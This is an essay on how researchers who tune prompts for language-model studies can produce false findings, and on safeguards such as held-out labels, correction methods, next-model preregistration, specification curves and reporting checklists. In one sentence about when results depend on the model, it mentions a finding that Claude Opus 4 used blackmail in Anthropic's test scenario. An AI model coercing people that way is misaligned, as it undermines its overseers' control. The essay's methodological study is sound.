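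The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so no single item has much influence on what the researcher learns. In the experiment with random data, the algorithm prevented the overfitting.

*The Generic Holdout* summarizes the theoretical limits on how many questions a researcher can safely ask with *n* items. The number grows exponentially with *n* if the researcher fixes the questions in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers, it grows only linearly, or quadratically with a method like Thresholdout.

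These growth rates are of little use for judging small data sets. A standard worst-case bound requires about 1,200 items to measure ten fixed prompts to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence for all ten together. If each prompt depends on the previous scores, the researcher can use a fresh set of 1,200 for each one, or 12,000 in all. The theorem for Thresholdout would require about four million items, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend its constants for practical use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 held-out items. Still, someone with 150 Evaluate comments would do better to label another 150 than to use Thresholdout.

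### Reporting after an automated search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied how to report results after a program has searched for good prompts. In one simulation, every prompt had the same true accuracy of about 60%. The best score on 500 items was 1.5 points too high with three prompts and 4.0 points too high with 50. These errors are far smaller than the 13 to 20 points Hu and Tang found with 16 items, mainly because the set was much larger.

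But even a small bias can decide a comparison. When one system was tested with 50 prompts and an equally good one with three, the system with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time. When researchers tune the prompt for their own method but use a single standard prompt for its rivals, their method gets the same advantage. Giving every method the same number of attempts reduces this bias, and scoring each method's best prompt on new items removes it.

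Zhang and colleagues propose a reporting method called SIREN, which starts once the search has produced a final list of candidate prompts. It randomly splits a separate pool of items in half. Scores on one half set each prompt's weight, and scores on the other half measure performance with those weights. SIREN repeats this ten times and averages the results. It also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the weights, without rerunning the search.

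In tests of SIREN with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, the best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence for SIREN than it looks, because the reference value used SIREN's own weights, which were almost equal. For example, two prompts that scored 80% and 70% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference was therefore close to the average accuracy of all the candidates, which the best prompt should exceed even without luck.

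Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The best prompt's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24. For a researcher who plans to use only the best prompt, the simpler score was just as accurate in these tests, since it also came from items the search had not used. The results therefore support keeping the search and the measurement separate, but give little reason to prefer SIREN's weights. SIREN's guarantees also require a fixed list of candidates, so they no longer apply if the researcher sees the result and writes another prompt. Zhang and colleagues leave such open-ended searches to future work.

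### Correcting estimates with human labels

An unbiased accuracy score measures how often the model is wrong but doesn't remove the errors from the data. Fang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with simulated data on students' performance and the specificity of their goals. The true slope was 0.50, but random errors in the specificity scores reduced the estimate to 0.29. Adding one point to every specificity score left the slope almost unchanged at 0.49 but made the scores themselves misleading.

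Human labels can also correct such errors. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the model's labels for most items and human labels for a random sample, where it measures how far the model is off. For a simple percentage, the basic formula is

corrected estimate = mean(model labels) + mean(human label − model label).

The first mean covers all the items that only the model labelled, and the second covers the sample that people labelled too.

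Suppose the model labels 10,000 Courier comments and calls 46% of them hostile. The assistants label another 250 chosen at random. Among these, the model wrongly marks 26 comments as hostile and misses 11 hostile ones, so its count is 15 too high, or 6% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 40%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 250 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.1 points, and about 400 would be needed to match the corrected estimate's precision.

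The benefit depends on the model's accuracy. If the model had disagreed with the assistants on 75 of the 250 comments, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the model's labels. More advanced versions avoid this by giving poor model labels less weight.

Design-based supervised learning, developed by Egami and colleagues, is similar. The researcher selects items for human labelling with known probabilities, then weights each error found in the sample to account for errors in the items that nobody checked. If the assistants check one comment in 40, each error they find counts 40 times. A harmless comment that the model called hostile (1 instead of 0) then gets the value 1 − 40 = −39. This value makes no sense for a single comment, but the average over all comments is correct. The method requires only that every item had a known chance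 of selection, so the model's errors don't have to be random.

Both methods make prompt hacking less rewarding. A prompt that labels too many Courier comments as hostile also gets a larger correction, so changing the wording mainly affects the precision of the estimate. But this works only if the human labels come from items that were not used to develop the prompt. The researcher has already revised the prompt to fix many of its errors on the Explore comments, so a correction based on those comments would be too small. The researcher also has to correct each newspaper separately, since the model may make different errors for each.

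### How 21 techniques compared

Baumann and colleagues tested how well human labels protect against wrong conclusions in their annotation tasks. They chose the items for human labelling at random, by the model's low confidence, or with a program that predicts where the model will be wrong. They then analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or mixed the two and applied a correction. Whenever they used model labels, they picked the model at random, always used GPT-4o, or took the best performer on the human-labelled items. These combinations made 21 techniques.

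| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Model labels, alone or mixed with human labels, uncorrected | 30–38% false positives |
| 100 human labels alone | About 10% false positives |
| 100 or more human labels, with confidence-driven inference | About 5% false positives |
| 1,000 human labels alone | About 20% overall risk of a wrong conclusion |

Confidence-driven inference, which focuses human labelling on likely errors and adjusts for that selection, greatly reduced false positives, as did design-based supervised learning. However, the share of real differences that the analysis missed was up to 60 percentage points higher with these corrections than with the uncorrected mixture. The uncorrected analysis is overconfident because it treats thousands of model labels as if they were correct, so it reports more differences, both real and false.

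The low false positive rate for 100 human labels has the same drawback. With 50 comments from each newspaper, a test would miss a true difference between 50% and 30% almost half the time, and one between 40% and 30% more than 80% of the time. Tests on small samples rarely produce false positives partly because they rarely detect any difference. Random labels produced few false positives for the same reason.

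The case for using human labels alone is stronger with 1,000 of them, because they gave the best balance between false positives and missed differences. But the comparison favoured human labels in two ways. Baumann and colleagues had removed items on which the annotators disagreed, and treated the remaining labels as free of error. They also judged conclusions against the full set of human labels, and the sample could make up as much as 70% of that set. In a study with 100,000 texts and 1,000 human labels, the sample would cover only 1% of the texts, and good model labels could add more.

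The other choices mattered less. The three ways of choosing items for human labelling gave similar results, and picking the best-performing model reduced the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Baumann and colleagues suggest using human labels alone or confidence-driven inference when a false discovery would be worse than a missed effect, and the uncorrected mixture when a missed effect would be worse. But a false positive rate of 30% or more seems unacceptable in most research, so collecting more human labels seems the better way to avoid missing effects.

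### What a clean split cannot establish

The Evaluate score measures agreement with the human labels, which may not capture the intended concept. In the guide by Fang and colleagues, a model rated how specific students' goals were, and its scores were consistently too high. Its explanations showed that it also gave higher scores to goals that were measurable and actionable, which are different qualities. The researchers could correct this because the experts had rated specificity alone. If the experts had also confused these qualities with specificity, the model's scores would have matched theirs, and the held-out score would have been high.

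Findings can also be wrong despite a high score, as in Baumann and colleagues' essay task, so the Evaluate results should include false alarms and misses for each group.

Behaviour tests without correct answers have no labels to split between prompt development and final measurement. Researchers can still run the final prompt on new scenarios, but this shows only whether the behaviour carries over to similar ones. If an LLM judge classifies the transcripts, its classifications can usually be checked against human labels. The researcher can develop the judge's prompt on one part of a human-labelled sample and measure the judge's accuracy on the rest.

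## Preregistering prompts and reporting many of them

Readers usually have to trust that a researcher did not use the held-out items while writing the prompt, because they cannot check. Preregistration removes some of the need for this trust. The researcher files a dated plan with a registry such as AsPredicted or OSF, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper.

### Why ordinary preregistration is weak here

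In a study with human participants, the data do not exist when the researcher registers the plan. A language model can answer at any time, so the newspaper researcher could try ten prompts on Monday, register on Tuesday the one that showed the expected difference, and run it officially on Wednesday. A false positive from a human pilot has only the usual 5% chance of recurring with new participants, but the model will label the same 200 comments on Wednesday almost exactly as it did on Monday. The registered test then appears to have a 5% false positive rate, although ten private attempts have up to a 40% chance of producing a false positive to register.

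The worry that researchers can explore preliminary data and then decide which studies to register is older than experiments on language models. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) cites Sørensen and Rothman, who made this argument in 2010.

Under Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, researchers register the exact model version, the settings, the full prompt text and the rules for handling refusals. They also state how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. If they still need a pilot, they can register decision rules for it, such as adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy falls below 20%. Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can lie about all this. The template is more useful to honest researchers, who might otherwise never count their attempts.

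Horton also doubts that registration makes sense for experiments that cost a dollar. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need it more, and that researchers already register meta-analyses, although the studies they combine are public. The comparison supports writing down a plan, but registration has the same weakness there, since anyone planning a meta-analysis can read the studies first.

### Registering for the next model

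Thomas and colleagues propose running the registered study on a model that did not exist when the researcher wrote the plan:

1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. They preregister the whole procedure, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait until a developer releases the first eligible model.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

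The researcher can no longer tune the prompt on the model that produces the final data, unless they have early access to it. This helps only if a prompt that produces a false result on one model usually does not produce one on the next.

The registration has to define the eligible models precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of invalid answers. The newspaper researcher might register version seven of the prompt for "the first general-purpose model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI released after 1 March, excluding small versions". They could add that they will move to the next model if more than 5% of the labels are unusable.

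To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues imagined a researcher who wants to reach a false conclusion. In the review task, a model classifies 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any "AI" label counts as an error. In the diet task, a model reads what people ate on two consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. Nobody intervened between the two days, and the second day was lower in about half of the pairs, but the imagined researcher claims that an intervention reduced calorie intake.

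They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Three configurations push the model towards the desired answer, for instance by suggesting that people often make healthier choices on the second day. The others vary the instructions more neutrally, add worked examples, change the sampling settings or present ten items at once. A configuration counts as a "hack" of a model if at least 3% of the reviews are labelled "AI", or if the second day comes out lower in at least 53% of the diet pairs. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that do not recur when the same configuration is run on the next model that gives valid output.

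| | Review task | Diet task |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% | about 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks among valid results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that did not recur | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model after that date was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed to hack Grok 4.20.

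### How much of the mitigation is chance

The threshold in the diet task is very low. If the prompts had no effect and all 100 answers were fair coin flips, 53 or more would favour the second day about 31% of the time. A hack would then fail to recur about 69% of the time, close to the reported 72.7%. Thomas and colleagues put the 5% significance level at 59% and chose the lower threshold to make small shifts detectable. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither configuration reached 59% again on the next model, but two cases are too few to give a meaningful rate.

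The coin-flip calculation is only a rough guide, because every model and prompt judged the same 100 pairs. The second day was truly lower in 49 of them, so a model that judged every pair correctly would score 49% each time and never cross the line. A model that judged 80% of pairs correctly, with mistakes equally likely in both directions, would cross it about 22% of the time. Reusing pairs can also make hacks more likely to recur. If most models misjudge some pairs in the same direction, a prompt that crosses the line on one model is more likely to cross it on the next.

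The published results provide a better baseline. Across all valid results in the diet task, 24% crossed the line. After a hack, the next model crossed it in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so knowing that a configuration had hacked one model was almost no help in predicting whether it would hack the next. The three slanted prompts even crossed the line less often than the others, in 8 of 52 results (15%) compared with 36 of 132 (27%). Most of the diet hacks were probably lucky scores, so the task hardly tests whether the protocol stops a prompt that really pushes a model towards an answer.

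The preregistered run has the same problem, since six of its seven hacks came from the diet task. One of those six configurations also hacked Grok 4.20, but so did two of the five that had not hacked GPT 5.4. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the mitigation rate is also wide, from about 49% to 97%.

The review task is more informative. There, 12% of all valid results were hacks, but 26% of hacks recurred, so some prompts had an effect that carried over. Four of the six recurrences came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11 to 13% of the reviews as AI-written with those prompts, and none with the eight prompts that presented one review at a time. The slanted prompts also worked better here, producing ten hacks in 57 results, but eight of the ten failed on the next model. This is the most direct evidence that the protocol can block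 a slanted prompt, though it rests on only ten cases.

Changing the model also seems to remove more hacks than repeating the run. Two configurations used the same plain prompt at temperature zero and differed only in top-p, which restricts the model to the most likely words. Top-p should make no difference at temperature zero, so comparing the two is close to a rerun. Together they produced 12 hacks in the diet task, and in 4 of the 12 (33%) the other configuration did not hack the same model. The corresponding rate for moving to the next model was 73%. New diet pairs might have worked just as well, though, because one model's mistakes on 100 particular pairs may not recur on other pairs.

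### True effects, waiting times and evasion

Because a protocol that blocked every finding would have a mitigation rate of 100%, Thomas and colleagues also checked whether real effects survive. They resampled the diet pairs so that the second day was truly lower in 55 to 95% of them and counted how often an effect detected on one model reappeared on the next. Effects reappeared about as often as when they measured again with the same model.

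This suggests that changing models reduces statistical power only slightly, but the test again used the 53% threshold, which makes small effects easy to detect. If the true rate were 55%, the observed rate would reach 53% in about 69% of samples of 100 pairs, but would reach 59% in only about 24%, even with perfectly accurate labels. A researcher who wants both a conventional significance test and a good chance of finding a small effect needs more pairs.

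The wait for the next model is short if several developers' models are eligible. For a registration on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait was 10.3 days and the mean 14.5. The longest gap, over the winter, lasted seven weeks. The wait can be much longer if the study is limited to one developer. Two of Google's eligible models, for example, came out 89 days apart. The next model may also fail to run the registered procedure. In the diet task, 36 of the 220 combinations of model and configuration gave no valid result, and two Gemini models gave none in any configuration.

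Thomas and colleagues considered several ways to get around the protocol. A researcher could register the configuration with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had hacked the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more in both cases. It was at least 50% for each developer separately, although the numbers of hacks were small.

A researcher could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations and that OSF eventually makes registrations public. These are modest obstacles. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), OSF allowed researchers to keep a registration private for four years and AsPredicted allowed it indefinitely. A journal could ask for a list of all related registrations but would have to rely on the researcher to supply it.

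Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection, because the researcher could search for a prompt that works on the new model. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that hacked them.

The protocol is weakest against a bias written explicitly into the prompt. The newspaper study's prompt has clear instructions about sarcasm and polite threats, so the next model will probably follow them too and reproduce the false difference. A more capable model may follow them even more consistently. To catch this bias, the researcher needs a set of human labels, covering both newspapers, that was not used in writing the prompt.

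### When the result truly depends on the model

If a result fails on the next model, it may have been a product of the search, or it may have been true of the original model and false of its successor. The protocol cannot distinguish between these explanations.

This matters less for a study that uses the model as an instrument. Newspaper readers do not become more hostile when a developer releases a new model, so a difference that appears with only one model is poor evidence about the readers. But the new model may be worse at the task. A registered accuracy check on human-labelled comments would show this, and the plan can require the next model to pass it before the researcher looks at the difference between the newspapers.

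Researchers cannot test a claim about a particular model by running the next one. Newer Claude models rarely or never use blackmail in Anthropic's scenario, so someone who had registered that scenario for a later release could have recorded a failed replication, although the finding about Claude Opus 4 was correct. For such claims, registering a test of the same model on new scenarios or questions makes more sense. A colleague can write these after the registration, so that nobody can try the prompts on them beforehand.

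A claim about language models in general needs to be tested on more than one successor model. Success on the next model is useful evidence for the claim, and failure shows that it was too broad.

### Specification curves over prompts

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that registration adds nothing to a reader's judgement if researchers explain their choices, publish their data and code, and show that the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. Vaccaro points out that published code does not reveal discarded prompts, but a researcher can run many prompts and report all of the results.

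A specification curve displays many results together. The researcher lists the options for each choice, runs every reasonable combination and sorts the results from lowest to highest. A grid underneath shows which options produced each result. *IPMAN* (2026) gives an example from conventional statistics in which five choices with 2, 2, 2, 6 and 3 options multiply to 144 specifications. For the newspaper study, seven versions of the rubric, four arrangements of the system and user prompts, three models and two ways of handling refusals would make 168.

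The curve also shows which choices matter. A common measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in results that goes with one choice:

η² = variation between the averages for each option / total variation.

Suppose a study estimates the difference between the newspapers with two prompt wordings and two models. With wording A, the estimates from the two models are 10 and 14 percentage points, and with wording B they are 20 and 24. The average estimate is 12 for wording A and 22 for wording B, while it is 15 for the first model and 19 for the second. Wording therefore explains 86% of the variance in the estimates (η² = 0.86) and the model explains 14% (η² = 0.14), so the choice of wording is the greater concern.

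Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied this method to simulated survey respondents. They used three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters. Their grid of 2,592 cells combined six models with different personas, question framings, system prompt styles, temperatures and numbers of worked examples. They analysed 600 specifications.

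The difference between the parties was in the expected direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third, all above the threshold of about 49% derived from random permutations. The most influential choice depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question mattered more than the model, with an η² of 0.160 compared with 0.065, a statistically significant difference. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. A researcher who varied only the model would therefore have missed the main source of variation on gun control.

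These shares are fairly small. If no other choice on gun control exceeded 0.065, the six choices together account for at most 0.485, assuming the shares add up in the usual way. The rest comes from combinations of choices and from chance. A choice with a modest average effect can still change individual results, as with the wrong conclusions in annotation studies.

On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated difference between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the difference among real voters. If 30 percentage points separated the real parties, the simulation would show a gap of 51 to 65. So a finding can hold under nearly every prompt and still be badly wrong about people, and here only the comparison with human answers revealed the error.

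Vaccaro's specification curve shows less stable results. It covers nine models and 2,430 specifications in a test of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. On the anchoring index, zero means no effect, and typical human values lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The results range from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could report human-like anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. They could even pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

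However, not all of this spread shows the result is arbitrary. The specifications include five estimation questions and three distances between the anchor and the answer, and anchoring could be real and still vary with both, as it might in an experiment with people. A curve is easier to interpret if it separates choices that should not matter, such as two wordings with the same meaning, from changes to the experiment itself. Vaccaro presents the curve as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models show anchoring.

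### Who chooses the prompts

Thomas and colleagues object that the researcher also chooses which prompts enter the curve, so selective reporting is still possible. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) makes a similar point about studies that test several prompts to find a good one. The selected prompt is only the best of a limited set that reflects the researcher's intuitions.

The choice of prompts can easily change the headline figure. Suppose six of ten prompts show that the Courier is more hostile. Adding ten close paraphrases of one of those six would raise the share from 60% to 80%, although the researcher would have learned almost nothing new. The 95% in the study by Crainic and colleagues is therefore not the probability that the finding is true. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explicitly does not treat specifications as a random sample of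 possible analyses, or their frequencies as probabilities.

Readers can still inspect a published set. They can count the paraphrases as one prompt, look at each model separately, or point out a missing option and run it. None of this is possible when a paper reports a single prompt. But readers see only the options that the researcher included. If the researcher removed a group of prompts after seeing the results, the published curve would look just as complete.

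Fixing the set of prompts and settings before running it closes most of this gap. Vaccaro recommends registering all the models, prompt variants and settings, along with the rule for combining the results, such as an average or the worst case. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) enforces a similar order when AI agents reanalyse 324 published papers. One agent fixes the grid of alternative analyses before any agent estimates them, and the agents may not read critiques of the paper they are reanalysing. This works well for analyses of existing data, but with prompts the researcher may still have tried some options privately before registering them. A large grid does make it harder to hide an inconvenient option.

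Researchers can also have someone else, or AI agents, propose the options. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different personas analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. After a review for major methodological errors, 4,392 specifications remained. Agents can suggest choices that one researcher would overlook, but they may also all miss the same ones, especially if they run on the same model. Translating a prompt into another language and back, as Horton suggests, gives the researcher less control over the wording but varies little else.

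Even a large set of prompts can leave out the option that matters. Simulated voters may seem too partisan because most prompts describe them mainly by party and demographics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) instead gives some personas opinions that depart from their party's line, such as a strong Democrat with comparatively conservative views on taxes. A curve without such personas could not show whether they change the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state which results stayed stable, which changed, and which assumptions they left untested.

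### Cost and protection compared

Labelling 200 comments once takes 200 calls to a model. The 168 specifications of the newspaper study need only 84 sets of labels, from 28 prompts on each of three models, because changing how the researcher counts refusals requires no new calls. The total of 16,800 calls is affordable for short comments but not always for simulations with many interacting agents.

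Researchers can make fewer model calls by changing one choice at a time. *ODD+LLM* (2026) tested six choices in a social simulation with 8 versions, each run 20 times. Testing every combination would have required 64 versions. Leaving out one item from the specification produced a qualitatively different outcome. However, this design misses effects that appear only when two choices change together.

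Registering for the next model takes far fewer calls, since the researcher runs the final procedure once, but it means waiting for a release. The two methods also protect against different problems:

| Problem | Registering for the next model | Specification curve |
|---|---|---|
| Private search for a lucky prompt | Blocks it if the result does not carry over | Exposes it if the set includes prompts that give other results |
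| Slanted instruction that most models follow | Little protection | Exposes it if other prompts lack the instruction |
| Leaving out unwelcome configurations | Prevents it if the researcher filed only one registration | Prevents it only if the researcher fixed the set in advance |
| Error shared by all models and prompts | No protection | No protection |
| Claim about one particular model | Unsuitable | Suitable |

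A researcher with the time and money can combine preregistration with reporting many prompts by registering a modest set of prompts and running all of them on the first eligible model. For the newspaper study, the researcher could register all 28 combinations of rubric and placement, then report the average difference between the newspapers as the main result, along with the full range of differences. This would take 5,600 calls. If all seven rubrics came from the same selective corrections, they could still share a bias, so at least one should come from someone who has not seen the model's outputs. The researcher would also still need human labels for a random sample of comments from each newspaper.

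## What studies disclose about their prompts and what they should

Publishing the final prompt lets others rerun a study, but a successful rerun does not show how the researcher arrived at that prompt. Suppose one researcher writes a single prompt and finds a significant difference between the newspapers, while another writes ten and publishes one that gives a significant difference. Rerunning either published prompt will reproduce its result, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart this way.

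Readers need to know how many prompts researchers tried because the number can greatly affect the share of significant findings that are false. Suppose half of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and a single prompt gives a significant result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. If researchers write one prompt per hypothesis, about 6% of their significant findings are false. If they try ten and publish a significant result whenever any prompt gives one, the share rises to about 29%, assuming the prompts make independent errors.

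The exact prompt is still worth publishing, because a sceptic can run variations of it on the same comments. A description is no substitute, because it can omit wording that affects the output. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which asking a model to "calculate" a liver category instead of "determine" it led to substantially different outputs.

A study's results may not be reproducible even when its prompt and code are available. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an examination of 85 conference papers from 2024. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and provided materials such as code, only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

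Researchers who reuse a published prompt can also get different results if the paper doesn't specify the model version. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) reimplemented a method for detecting hate speech whose original paper named the model only as GPT-4. With the same prompt template, one version of the model caught 82% of the hateful posts, another 62% and a third 41%.

### What published papers report

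Several reviews have counted how often papers provide their prompts. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 medical studies from leading journals against MI-CLEAR-LLM, the checklist by Park and colleagues. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences.

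| Field | Papers that give the exact prompts | What papers report about prompt development |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (159 studies) | 49.1% | 46.5% describe prompt testing, 15.7% explain the wording |
| Radiology (246 studies) | 41.1% | Not assessed |
| Software engineering (286 papers) | 69.6% | 46.5% mention refining prompts, 44.1% give results for several prompts |

The reviewers used different criteria, so the table does not show that software engineers are more open than radiologists. The criteria for prompt development were also lenient. Ko and colleagues counted studies that described a process such as "iterative development", and Korn and colleagues counted any mention of testing or tuning, even without details. A paper could therefore count as disclosing its prompt development without giving the number of versions. The 44.1% of papers that give results for several prompts come closer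 to what a reader needs, but some may compare only planned alternatives, such as a prompt with and without examples, which does not tell readers about discarded drafts.

More than half of the software engineering papers (53.5%) give no sign that the researchers refined their prompts. Some researchers may have used their first prompt, but readers cannot distinguish them from those who did not report their revisions. Researchers who kept their first prompt could make that clear with a sentence such as "We wrote one prompt and did not change it."

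The medical review also found that only 13.2% of studies clearly reported whether any test data had been used to train the model or develop the prompt. In the rest, readers cannot tell whether the accuracy score comes from items used to develop the prompt. All of these studies appeared before the first version of the checklist, so the figures reflect what researchers did without its guidance.

Checklists did not visibly improve reporting at first. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies from before and after July 25, 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM, another medical checklist, was published. The share reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, while the share reporting only examples or excerpts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. The review ended in December 2024, and many of the later studies were probably finished before the checklist came out. The drop is poor evidence that checklists do harm,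 but it shows that reporting was not improving on its own.

Reporting can be especially thin when a study uses both a system prompt and a user prompt. Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026), in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, looked for the system prompt, the user prompt and the model settings in eight studies of chatbots. No study reported more than one of these. One gave the system prompt, two gave the user prompt, two gave model settings, and three gave nothing. Patients write most of the user messages in a chatbot, so the system prompt is the part that researchers control most directly. The one study that reported it was also the only one to cite a reporting guideline, although a single case cannot show that the guideline was the reason.

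Evertz and colleagues looked for nine methodological problems in 72 security and software engineering papers from 2023 and 2024. One of these, "prompt sensitivity", means using the same prompt for every model and experiment, or using a prompt too vague for the task. They found it, or thought it likely, in 23 papers (31.9%), and only five of those discussed it. Across all nine problems, the papers discussed 15.7% of the cases. Evertz and colleagues did not check whether papers disclosed earlier prompts. They advise adapting prompts to each model, which makes such disclosure more important because researchers will then write more versions and may put more effort into a favoured model.

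Korn and colleagues' own article shares most of a prompt but little of its history. They used three language models to find relevant papers, and they print the system prompt except for its four examples. They say they tried various prompts and chose the one that found the largest number of relevant papers, but they don't report how many they tried or how the rejected ones scored. With the chosen prompt, the three models together found 98% of the relevant papers in a hand-screened set. If the researchers also used this set to choose the prompt, as their description suggests, that figure is probably slightly too high. The effect on their review should be small, but readers need the missing numbers to judge it.

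### What the reporting standards ask for

Under recent checklists, researchers should report more than the final prompt. Park and colleagues updated MI-CLEAR-LLM in 2025 for studies of how accurately models perform medical tasks. *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) covers the behavioural and social sciences. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) covers chatbots that summarize medical evidence or give health advice. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) covers medical research more broadly, and Baltes and colleagues cover software engineering.

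| Standard | Final prompt | Development history | Results of earlier versions | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | Full text of representative prompts | Summary, such as number of iterations and interim versions | Failed attempts encouraged | When known |
| GUIDE-LLM | Exact text where possible | Nature and extent of changes, and whether they responded to outputs | Not requested | Separate item |
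| CHART | Yes | How the prompts evolved, their sources and the people involved | Not requested | No separate item |
| REFINE | Full text | Version history, people involved and data used | Effect of revisions on performance | No separate item |
| Baltes and colleagues | Required | Recommended | Recommended: how researchers compared versions | As far as accessible |

All of these standards cover a prompt's history as well as its final text, but they differ in how strongly they call for the history. CHART and REFINE each list it as a separate item, and CHART also includes it in the checklist for abstracts. Baltes and colleagues write that researchers "must" publish all prompts but only "should" explain how they developed them. They recommend at least a summary of how the prompts changed if early versions are no longer available. They also want researchers to report when a language model suggested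 a change to the prompt.

GUIDE-LLM covers the prompt's history in the explanation for an item called "Exact prompt(s) reported", so an author in a hurry could paste in only the final prompt. The explanation is still the most pointed of the five, because Feuerriegel and colleagues ask in it whether the researcher planned the changes in advance or made them in response to interim outputs. They give selective reporting as a reason for this question. Researchers who answer it have to say whether they only fixed the output format or reread surprising labels.

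Mese and colleagues ask for the most disclosure. They ask researchers to provide a version history that summarizes the major changes to the prompt and includes the data used during development, and to confirm that they used no test data to improve the prompt. REFINE defines "testing" as a single final evaluation on unseen data, with no design choices based on its results.

People who know the test data can write prompts that favour it, even if they never run a prompt on it. Of the five standards, only Park and colleagues' spells this out, and it recommends stating whether the prompt's developers were blinded to the test data. As a good example, Park and colleagues quote a study of liver MRI reports that used 20 invented reports to develop the prompt, 140 others for the internal test and 72 genuine reports for an external test. None of the published examples they quote gives the number of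 prompt versions, which suggests that good examples of reporting this number are still hard to find.

The instructions on system prompts are less clear. "When known" is a sensible condition for the hidden instructions that a chat app adds, but researchers always know the system prompts they wrote. Park and colleagues cover that case elsewhere by asking for custom instructions, such as "You are an experienced physician". GUIDE-LLM avoids the ambiguity with a separate entry for system-wide instructions. No item in CHART or REFINE names the system prompt, so an author could overlook it and supply only the questions sent to the model.

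None of the five standards covers how prompt revisions change a study's main finding, an omission that matters for the newspaper study. Under REFINE, researchers report how revisions affected the quality of the output, which they could do with accuracy scores. But two prompts can have the same accuracy and give different answers about which newspaper is more hostile. Researchers should therefore also report their main finding under the prompt versions they rejected.

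A general item about prompt development is also easy to satisfy with a sentence such as "We refined the prompt iteratively until it performed well." Readers learn from this that the researcher made choices after seeing outputs, but not how many or on which data. Reviewers may accept it anyway. Korn and colleagues analysed 89 survey responses from members of the committees that select papers for the three conferences. About 69% considered the exact prompts essential, but only 29% said the same about how the researchers had refined them, and another 52% called that information desirable.

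### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure can be short. This one describes an invented version of the newspaper study:

> We wrote 12 versions of the system prompt after reading labels for 100 development comments, with newspaper names hidden. Seven edits addressed sarcasm, three addressed polite threats and one changed the output format. The user prompt contained only the comment and never changed. We scored five versions on 250 other comments and chose version 9, the most accurate. On 12 October we froze both prompts, the model version, all settings and the analysis. Version 9 then matched 126 of 150 held-out labels (84%). Among 10,000 unlabelled comments, it marked 6 percentage points more Courier than Herald comments as hostile. The other four versions we had scored gave differences of 1 to 7 points. We did not run the remaining seven versions on these comments. The supplement contains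 every version and the log.

The sentence about the rejected finalists is the most informative. If the 10,000 comments come equally from both newspapers and about 40% are hostile, the difference has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a 6-point difference is clearly significant and a 1-point difference is not. Readers who saw only the final prompt and its accuracy would not know that a researcher who chose another of the five finalists might have reported no difference between the newspapers.

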